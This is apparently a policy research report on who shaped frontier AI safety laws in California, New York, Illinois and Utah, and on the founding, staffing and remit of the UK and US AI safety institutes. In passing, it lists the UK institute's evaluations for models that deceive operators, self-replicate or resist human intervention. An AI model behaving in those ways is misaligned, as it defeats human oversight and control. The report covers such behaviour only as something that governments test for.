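The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million maximum would have applied only to repeat violations in the most serious of the three tiers the committee set in July. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would have carried a penalty of up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation. The middle tier went up to $100,000. A knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe would have carried a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $10 million after that.

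The law sets a single limit of $1 million per violation, and the penalty depends on severity. That limit is a tenth of the earlier maximum for the worst repeat offenders, but a hundred times the earlier limit for harmless mistakes. Business groups complained in September that a company could now be fined $1 million for a paperwork error and would no longer have a chance to correct it first.

Both versions are much milder than SB 1047, which capped penalties for harm at 10% of the cost of training compute for a first offence and 30% for repeat offences. For a covered model, the 10% cap came to at least $10 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Publicity and the risk of repeated fines probably matter more to such a company than any single fine.

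### The governor's part in the final text

Before Newsom had decided whether to sign, Encode told CalMatters that his office had helped to shape the last amendments (Johnson, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Encode had a motive to say so, because a governor would find it awkward to veto a bill he had helped to write. After the signing, Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Politicians often thank governors who sign their bills, so neither remark is strong evidence of his office's role.

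The changes themselves are more convincing evidence that the governor's staff influenced the bill. Until September, the bill had developers sending incident reports to the Attorney General, who is elected separately from the governor. The final version sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which answers to the governor. It also removes the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer and has the Department of Technology, another part of the governor's administration, recommend changes to the legislature. The governor's staff had a reason to move this work between state offices, while someone who wanted only to please companies had no particular reason to do so.

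The sponsors' support letter, as it appears in the Senate's analysis of 12 September, still describes the Attorney General's old powers. This also suggests that the sponsors did not design the new arrangement, since they might have promoted it if they had. The evidence is weak, because Assembly staff warned that advocates may not have had time to update their positions.

Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53. The Assembly committee said that Wiener had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Business groups thanked him for the changes but asked for more. They wanted 60 days to correct violations and an end to the test based on a company's size, and got neither. The final text was a compromise among the governor, Wiener, the opponents and the sponsors, and the sponsors appear to have lost most of the September arguments.

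### Anthropic's influence

Anthropic is the only major developer that openly supported the bill. Its letter describes features that Wiener introduced in the September amendments, such as confidential summaries of risks from internal use, so Anthropic must have written it after most of the text was settled. The endorsement may have made the bill easier to sign, but it cannot be the source of clauses that were already in the text.

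On 7 July, Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules that referred to a $100 million revenue threshold. Nine days later, the Assembly committee added that figure to the bill and cited Anthropic as its source. This is rare evidence of an official text drawing directly on a private document, and the document came from a company.

Wiener raised the figure less than two months later, in September, to $500 million for the heavier duties. Developers below that level have to publish only a short list of basic facts about each model. The business groups objected to any size test, and quoted the working group's warning that a small company such as China's DeepSeek could build an influential and risky model. The size test departs from the working group's report, which the law's supporters say it implements.

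Anthropic and the sponsors wanted similar things in 2025, and Moskovitz's early investment in the company allows critics to treat them as one network. But Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, which Encode had co-sponsored. If the company and the sponsors had been acting together all along, SB 1047 would probably have looked more like SB 53.

### What the veto reveals

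SB 1047 and SB 53 are useful to compare because they had the same author, two sponsors in common and the same compute threshold, and both went to the same governor. In 2024 the sponsors had enough influence to get SB 1047, a demanding bill, through both houses, but Newsom vetoed it. Its shutdown requirement, regulatory board, checks on cluster customers and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models did not become duties in SB 53.

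Newsom's stated objections only partly explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and costliest models. SB 53 is also limited to large models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to an even narrower group, companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If coverage had been his main concern, one would expect him to have vetoed SB 53 too. He more likely objected to how much SB 1047 demanded.

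The comparison is limited because Wiener and the sponsors knew what Newsom had rejected, so they may have left clauses out of SB 53 that they still wanted. Congress had also just tried to stop states from regulating AI, which gave a Democratic governor a reason to show that California would act. Support for the bill also grew, from 16 supporters listed by the Senate Judiciary Committee in April to 48 listed by the Senate in September. About half of the April supporters that were not sponsors worked on AI safety. The September list included large trade unions, the California Democratic Party and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group where Bruce Reed, formerly Biden's deputy chief of staff, led work on AI.

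Besides the sponsors' work, the strongest explanation for SB 53 is Wiener's own commitment. He had proposed frontier AI legislation in 2023, tried again after a veto, and could have taken most of SB 53 from the working group's report and his previous bill. Without the Secure AI Project, he would probably still have carried a transparency bill in 2025, though it might have been less detailed and its supporters less organised.

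The sponsors of SB 1047 may have had their largest effect through its defeat. Newsom set up the working group in response to the bill he had vetoed, and without SB 1047 there might have been no report by respected academics for Wiener to cite when he wrote SB 53. The sponsors share credit for SB 1047 with Wiener, and nobody in the safety field controlled the process that followed, but they helped start it, and it ended with SB 53 becoming law. Lawmakers in other states and in Congress have since copied parts of SB 53.

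### Bills on auditors

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that put audits into SB 53, also had her own AI auditing bill in 2025, AB 1405. It proposed a public register of AI auditors, with minimum standards for transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct and some protection for whistleblowers at auditing firms. The bill was in the Assembly Appropriations Committee when SB 53 had its April hearing. Bauer-Kahan's interest in auditing is a simpler explanation for the July amendment than pressure from the sponsors, whose draft had left audits out.

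Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in the same session, sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. As introduced, the bill would have had the state recognise private bodies that could certify AI models, and given developers who chose certification some protection from lawsuits. Both bills dealt with the shortage of qualified auditors, which was the committee's reason for delaying SB 53's audits until 2030. Neither began as a proposal from the three groups behind SB 53, so ideas about overseeing AI in Sacramento came from a wider range of sources than that bill's "Source" line suggests.

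## Comparing states: New York, Illinois and Utah

California's record is unusually full, but it cannot show whether SB 53 would have passed without its sponsors. Comparing other states helps a little. After Newsom's 2024 veto, legislators in New York, Illinois and Utah introduced similar bills, and at least one of SB 53's sponsors, Encode or the Secure AI Project, supported each one.

If similar bills with similar backers had different outcomes in different states, the backers alone do not explain the results, and some other difference between the states must have mattered. This evidence cannot show that the backers were unnecessary, which would require a state where a similar bill succeeded without them.

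### New York: the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, the Democratic Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, needed less help with the subject than most legislators. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked for an AI start-up before he entered politics. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), he said he wrote a first draft in August 2024 and collected edits from the major developers. He wrote a second version that December, published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June.

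Bores began work on the RAISE Act before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he did build on that bill. According to MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces*, his draft kept SB 1047's safety plans and outside audits and left out its regulatory board, public computing cluster and shutdown requirement. SB 1047's sponsors, including Encode, therefore had some influence on the RAISE Act even if none helped draft it.

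Claims of more direct influence have little evidence behind them. Encode's website reproduces an interviewer's introduction that lists the act among the group's victories. A supporter of the bill wrote in *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, "I'd like to think some of my previous advocacy was helpful here". Neither source provides a draft or a date as evidence. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for the bill, names Encode and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as fellow supporters, but their support does not show that they wrote any of it.

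The New York State Senate publishes the first version, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version legislators passed in June. The table shows both alongside the final version.

| Subject | First text, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on training compute | Same | Those with revenue above $500 million |
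| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | No provision |
| Models posing unreasonable risk | No release | No release | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Highest fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The audit requirement disappeared between March and June. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York passed the requirement and then dropped it under industry influence, but the June text doesn't include it, so Governor Kathy Hochul cannot have removed it. Bores was taking companies' edits at the time, so those edits are a likely cause, though another legislator could have asked for the cut. The limits on fines were lower in June than in March only for developers that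 had spent more than $200 million on compute.

Hochul made the later cuts. New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass after the governor signs a bill. In December 2025 she proposed replacing the whole act with text almost identical to SB 53 and reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

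Industry had been pressing Governor Hochul for months. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the act and other New York bills. In November, Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors and executives, said it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress.

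Bores and his Senate partner, Andrew Gounardes, won back some provisions before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a duty to report any that a developer reasonably believes have happened. The two legislators also got a new state office to oversee developers. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the compute-spending test, which would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

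Hochul used SB 53 to weaken a New York bill that Encode supported. After the amendments, New York's definition of a frontier model repeats word for word the compute threshold that SB 53 took from Biden's order, so someone who measured influence by matching texts would wrongly conclude that SB 53's sponsors had gained influence in New York.

### Illinois: SB 315

Illinois went further than New York or Utah. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must also give employees an anonymous way to report risks internally.

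In a memo he attached to his first bill, Bores wanted companies to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025). Illinois enacted all four demands, California three, and New York two.

Press accounts credit the bill to two Democrats, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, but do not name the person who suggested audits. The two legislators could have taken the idea from the July 2025 version of SB 53 or from Bores's first text, which had the same 90-day rule. That rule is a common legal formula, so the match is weak evidence of copying. Audits also appeared in the federal draft of June 2026, and a new Virginia law required officials to study them, as DLA Piper (2026) notes.

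The Secure AI Project influenced at least the details of Illinois's audit requirement. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Local news site Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments clarifying who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets addressed concerns from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. This is good evidence that the project influenced a clause that became law. But the amendments refined an audit duty that was apparently already in the bill, and Anthropic influenced the same clause.

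OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. The trade group TechNet objected in committee on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported. OpenAI had previously opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53. By 2026 it wanted similar state laws to add up to a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Audits may also have worried developers less in Illinois than they seem to have elsewhere, because the auditor checks a company against the safety framework the company wrote.

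The House passed SB 315 unanimously, and the Senate passed it almost unanimously. In New York, Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 that would restore yearly outside checks and have the state accredit the verifiers from 2029.

### Utah: HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House and a former Google sales manager, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. It used SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It added a requirement to publish child-protection plans for popular chatbots.

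The evidence of outside help is stronger in Utah than in New York. TechBuzz News (2026) reported that the Secure AI Project "helped shape the legislation". The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* found that one of the project's analysts registered as a Utah lobbyist in October 2025, before Fiefia introduced the bill, and that the project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, to lobby for it. Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 on 14 January. The two groups paid for a poll in which about nine in ten Utah voters supported requiring protocols to protect children, and Encode used the results in a mass-texting campaign.

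The funding behind this work is harder to classify. The Washington Examiner reports that Encode received $125,000 in 2024 from Hopelab, part of the Omidyar Network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. Neither funder focuses mainly on catastrophic AI risk. For the Secure AI Project, the newspaper cites only two leaders' past jobs at Open Philanthropy.

Fiefia also had his own reasons to act. His first-year bill on social media data had become law, and he co-chaired a task force on state AI policy at Future Caucus, a nonprofit network of younger legislators. Bores co-chaired the network's New York chapter. Ideas could have passed from New York to Utah through legislators who knew each other, without Encode's help.

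A House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", as Axios first reported. Officials also told Fiefia in several conversations that no changes would satisfy them, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. House leaders then held the bill on the floor.

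HB 286 probably never left the House. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the Senate. But according to Mintz (2026), the House had not yet voted on the bill at the end of February, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes that Fiefia withdrew it.

The letter is the most likely reason HB 286 stalled. The bill had met no opposition in committee, and it stalled soon after the letter arrived. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, had said that regulation "should be left to the states", so the resistance does not seem to have started with him. Legislators may have had private doubts and used the letter as an excuse to act on them. Voters did not punish Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

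### When there is no "Source" line

Investigators can look up a bill's outside sponsors in California, but not in New York, Illinois or Utah. In New York and Utah, a bill's "sponsor" is a legislator. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the official text of HB 286, lists Fiefia and Senator Michael McKell as sponsors and does not mention the Secure AI Project.

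The remaining sources are lobbying registrations, campaign-finance records and what people choose to reveal. Lobbying records are more likely to reveal groups that spend money. They include the American Innovators Network's contracts in Albany, but developers' edits to the RAISE Act are publicly known only because Bores mentioned them. A group that emailed him a free draft might have left no public trace. Encode's absence from an official list in New York is therefore almost no evidence about its role, whereas its absence from SB 53's "Source" line would have been real evidence against a role in that bill.

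### The four states side by side

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | Utah: HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main outside backers | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Tech Oversight Project | Secure AI Project, Encode | Secure AI Project, Encode |
| Their funders | Encode: broad foundations and two safety funders. Secure AI Project: probably safety funders. Economic Security: founded with Chris Hughes's money | Encode: as in California. Tech Oversight Project: unclear | As in California | As in California |
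| Content obtained | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Safety plans, faster incident reports | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, audits | None |
| Companies | Anthropic for; OpenAI, Google and Meta against | Trade groups and venture capitalists against | OpenAI and Anthropic for; TechNet against audits | No prominent part |
| Executive | Governor signed after cuts | Governor insisted on text close to SB 53 | Governor signed | White House opposed; governor favoured state regulation |
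| Outcome | In force | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | Withdrawn |

Largely the same small group of backers supported all four bills, but the results ranged from yearly audits to nothing, so their support alone was not enough to pass a bill. The results follow the positions of governors and the White House more closely. Hochul cut the RAISE Act down to something near SB 53, and the White House stopped a Utah bill that had no visible opposition in the state. Company support also coincided with stronger provisions in Illinois, but it's unclear which led to the other, since companies may endorse a bill once they expect it to pass.

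Four states are too few to separate these explanations. Utah was the only one with a Republican author and the only one to receive such a letter from the White House, so the effect of party cannot be distinguished from that of federal pressure. Illinois acted last, when the largest developers already had to comply with SB 53. Even four yes-or-no conditions, such as party, company support, executive support and an earlier law to copy, have 16 possible combinations, and four states can cover at most four of them.

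The laws in California, New York and Illinois are closer to one success for the same advocates than to three separate ones. New York's final text came largely from California's, and Illinois modelled its law on both, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

The choice of states also affects the comparison, because these bills attracted attention by passing or, in one case, because the White House attacked the bill. Bores told Tech Brew that legislators in Massachusetts, Vermont and Colorado had made similar efforts. A fairer test would include every state where a legislator proposed frontier rules, with or without help from Encode or the Secure AI Project, and compare how far the bills got.

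Utah may soon provide a cleaner comparison than one between states. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the 2027 session, and Utah legislators are considering whether to make audits mandatory. The bill would have the same author and much of the same text, so if the same groups support it again, a different result would point more clearly to whatever else had changed, starting with the White House's position.

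## Appointments and mandates: the UK and US AI safety institutes

No legislature voted on the text that founded either AI safety institute, so there are no bill versions to compare as there are in California and New York. The evidence comes from whom ministers and officials appointed, which outside groups they worked with, and what they wrote about each institute's purpose. The British government published far more of this material than the American government did.

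### From taskforce to institute

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. In June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Two months earlier he had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI", so his views were already public when ministers chose him. He reported to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan.

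The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). When Hogarth arrived, one of the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher: Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Hogarth gave these figures in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), and they support the defenders' claim that governments lacked expertise. He measured progress by his researchers' combined years of work on frontier AI, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October.

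On 26 October Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. Only its safety research and testing moved to the institute. DSIT kept the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* leaves out the jobs that DSIT kept when it describes the body's purpose as the same under every name.

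### Advisers and partners, one by one

By the end of October 2023, Hogarth had hired staff and named seven advisory board members and 11 partner organisations. The table shows which of them had received money from philanthropies concerned with catastrophic AI risk.

| Adviser or partner | Role | Money from safety philanthropies |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Open Philanthropy had supported his nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
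| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | One Open Philanthropy project grant to his institute, Mila |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the board | None known |
| Matt Collins, Anne Keast-Butler, Alex van Someren | Advisory board | None; national security officials |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board | None known; a family doctor |
| David Krueger | Researcher, until early 2024 | Yes |
| RAND, Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research | Partners | Yes, from Open Philanthropy |
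| ARC Evals (now METR) | Partner | Through ARC; share of its budget unclear |
| Apollo Research | Partner | Probably |
| Collective Intelligence Project, OpenMined | Partners | Unclear |
| Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Trail of Bits | Partners | Unlikely to be a main source of income; commercial firms |

Bengio's case shows why the size of a grant matters. Open Philanthropy gave his institute, Mila, $2.4 million, but Google gave it $10 million in three instalments from 2016, according to Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). If his institute's donors indicated his loyalties, he would therefore be closer to Google than to Open Philanthropy.

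The outside partners had closer ties to safety philanthropy than the board did. Four of the six that Hogarth announced in September had received money from Open Philanthropy. The proportion fell to about five of 11 by the end of October, as he added commercial firms. He had more than 20 partners by February 2024.

The UK government had few outside testers to choose from at the start. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, notes that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most evaluations took place inside the companies that built them. A government that wanted outside testers would have turned to groups like ARC Evals regardless of their donors. But Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for these few testers, so its grants may have mattered even though it had no part in choosing them.

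### The claim that effective altruists dominated

Politico wrote in October 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate the United Kingdom's efforts to regulate advanced AI", though the article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, mentions Britain only in passing. Byline Times made the case at greater length on 30 October, based on research by The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit.

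Byline Times's strongest material concerned Christiano. He had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when it made a 2017 grant to his employer, OpenAI. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier on the same subject, links to the disclosure of relationships on Open Philanthropy's page about the grant. Byline Times's claim that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies is less precise. If the money came as research grants, as is likely for an academic, much of it would have paid for students and equipment.

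The article also criticised Clifford's ties to industry. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company Clifford co-founded. The two complaints would lead to different predictions about policy, because an adviser who favoured DeepMind would want light rules, while many of Open Philanthropy's grantees wanted licences for companies like DeepMind.

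DSIT did not reply when The Citizens asked for comment. The taskforce had said in September that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but the department did not explain what that meant in practice. On a Politico podcast, Donelan defended the focus on frontier AI, arguing that nobody had done in-depth work on it alone. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* replied that many well-funded organisations already worked on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesman told Politico that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about such risk.

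Politico's claim fits the partners of September 2023 best. It fits the advisory board poorly, since three of its seven members were security officials and another was a doctor. The senior staff came mostly from industry and Oxford. By February 2024 the institute had three research directors, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield from Oxford and Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind. Some of them may have shared effective altruists' worries, but their appointments are not evidence of this. The government was not trying to regulate advanced AI through the taskforce, and the institute that followed had no power to regulate it.

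### Why the institute exists

Sunak shifted the taskforce's focus towards safety before most of its advisers arrived. On 12 June 2023 he described its £100 million as money for AI safety and announced that leading companies would give it early access to their models. The government named Hogarth as chair six days later, and Hogarth named his board and first partners in September. Hogarth, his board and the partners therefore could not have caused the shift as members of the taskforce, but Rajkumar and Clifford, who were already working with the government, could have contributed to it.

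The influence of company executives is better documented. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 about whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). On 24 May Sunak met Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Two weeks later he announced the safety summit.

The one good case for safety philanthropy's influence at this stage is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. The Center, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, published the statement on 30 May, between the Downing Street meeting and the summit announcement. It probably made a summit on the subject easier to justify. But the executives who had met Sunak also signed it, so he had heard from them before it appeared.

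Sunak had political reasons too. The Institute for Government thought the effort that went into the summit suggested he was thinking partly of his legacy. A summit host also needs something to announce. After the summit, Hogarth credited Sunak and Donelan with the decision to put the taskforce on a longer-term footing. Officials usually give ministers credit out of courtesy, but Hogarth had no other obvious reason to understate his own part. Without any safety-funded adviser, Sunak would probably still have created some body to test models in 2023, though it might have opened with fewer people who knew how to test them.

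### What it tests

Technical staff and partners had more say over the tests. The founding paper set out four areas, which differ from those in the first programme of tests, described by Hogarth three months later in the third progress report (Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*). Ministers changed the remit again in 2025.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Hogarth's report, February 2024 | After the renaming, February 2025 |
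|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Included | The focus of tests for misuse | Central |
| Disinformation and persuasion | Included | Not named | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Not named | Excluded |
| Loss of control | Deception, self-replication, resisting intervention | Deception, self-replication, building stronger AI | Not among the examples given; research continued |
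| Crime | Cybercrime | Not named | Fraud and child sexual abuse added |

The tests for loss of control have the clearest link to a partner. ARC Evals had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, looking for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". In September the taskforce announced that it would work closely with ARC Evals. In November DSIT wrote that the institute would test whether models could deceive their operators, "autonomously replicate, or adapt to human attempts to intervene". The evidence for the link is a funding tie, access and closely matching wording.

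This evidence still does not prove that ARC Evals caused the clause. The companies' July commitments to the White House already included tests for self-replication, so DSIT could have taken the idea from there. But ARC Evals had run its tests for two of those companies before that, and the companies' list may derive from its work. If so, ARC Evals had more influence than the British documents suggest, though through the companies. Either way, the institute would probably have tested for weapons and cyberattacks, since security officials on the board had their own reasons to want those tests.

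Hogarth also appointed people whose interests lay elsewhere. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to design social evaluations. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in AI's social harms, joined in October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second progress report. By February she and Krueger had stepped back, and Summerfield had taken over the work on societal impacts. Hogarth then described that work as measuring how AI systems affect people and what tasks people use them for. He did not mention discrimination, which the founding paper had listed. Nobody has published a record of who dropped it, and a short progress report may have left it out.

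### The powers it lacks

DSIT wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Nine companies had agreed at the summit to let governments test their next models before and after release.

These limits are evidence against the broader claim of capture. Researchers at safety-funded organisations had proposed a reporting duty and possible licences to the British government earlier in 2023, and the institute got neither. Sunak had said in his speech of 26 October that Britain would not rush to regulate, which suited the companies.

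The institute's powers did not grow when the government changed. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the party won the election that July. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced new protections, including possible reports of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

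Voluntary access has also proved fragile. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan confirmed in the same speech that the institute had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Later that month, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

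### From safety to security

In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, DSIT said the name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

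Critics saw the rebranding as a retreat. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes The Register's summary, "Enjoy your biased, racist AI", and reports complaints that safety covers much more than security. The institute's work changed less than its name. At the end of 2025 the institute (AISI) published a report on two years of tests in cyber security, biology, chemistry and software engineering. It had also started a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Some of the societal work also survived. Summerfield and colleagues published a large study that year of how chatbots change political opinions.

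The new remit fits the preferences of safety funders better than the old one did, because it kept catastrophic risks and dropped bias, which had never been their main concern. But this match is weak evidence that the funders or the staff asked for the change. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI, and the new American administration was hostile to work on bias. Diplomacy explains the exclusion of bias at least as well as staff preferences do, and no published memo shows that staff proposed it.

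Staff did gain a more direct route to the people who set the mandate. Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI, a grantee of Open Philanthropy, joined the taskforce from OpenAI in October 2023. She became the institute's chief technology officer and later the prime minister's adviser on AI as well. In September 2026 she gave up both posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with "a leading role in establishing" the institute. Hogarth announced her recruitment four days after Sunak announced the institute, so she is more likely to have shaped its programme than the decision to found it. Her tie to GovAI was also several years old by the time she advised a prime minister.

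In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split up DSIT, which had housed the institute, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that his government promised it another £120 million in October, more than the taskforce's original budget. It is hard to credit the people Hogarth hired in 2023 for the fact that three prime ministers from two parties have now kept the institute, although the quality of their tests probably helped.

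The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". In 2023 the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The new wording is less dramatic, but both versions leave staff wide discretion over which risks to study.

### The American institute

Sources disagree about where the American institute came from. Members of the House Science Committee traced it to Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023). Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) traced it to talks at the British summit. The order directed NIST to write guidance on testing but did not create an institute. The Biden administration announced one at the summit on 1 November, six days after Sunak announced his.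 The order set the tasks, but the British example more likely explains why the administration gave them to a separate body with that name.

The US institute had far less money than its British counterpart. In January 2024 four senators asked for $10 million to set it up, whereas the British taskforce had started with £100 million.

The Commerce Department had named seven senior people by April 2024. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from an economic policy role at the White House. The chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was a long-serving NIST scientist. Christiano became head of AI safety, responsible for designing tests of frontier models. He is the only one of the seven with a clear history at a safety-funded organisation. In March, VentureBeat had reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff threatened to resign over his expected appointment.

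Christiano links the two institutes more directly than any document does. He advised the British taskforce in 2023 and ran tests for the American institute in 2024, so the American institute's interest in testing for dangerous capabilities is not independent confirmation of the British choice. As in London, the safety-funded specialist got a post that shaped the tests, while career officials and political appointees held most of the other posts.

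### The planned partnership with RAND

On 14 December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the institute's research grants. Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, said NIST had told staff on 2 November that it planned to fund two outside groups. NIST had apparently held no competition and had published no notice. It did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

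The letter did not name the groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one as RAND, citing an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy specialist at a large technology company. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny this, and RAND did not answer questions about the partnership. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

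Circumstantial evidence supports the report. The letter's footnotes cite a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. The study was apparently one led by Christopher Mouton, whom the British taskforce had named as a partner in September along with Jeff Alstott. But a company employee may have had a motive to embarrass RAND, which had recommended licensing AI developers. RAND's involvement is therefore likely but not established, and a plan to award a grant shows at most that NIST wanted RAND's help.

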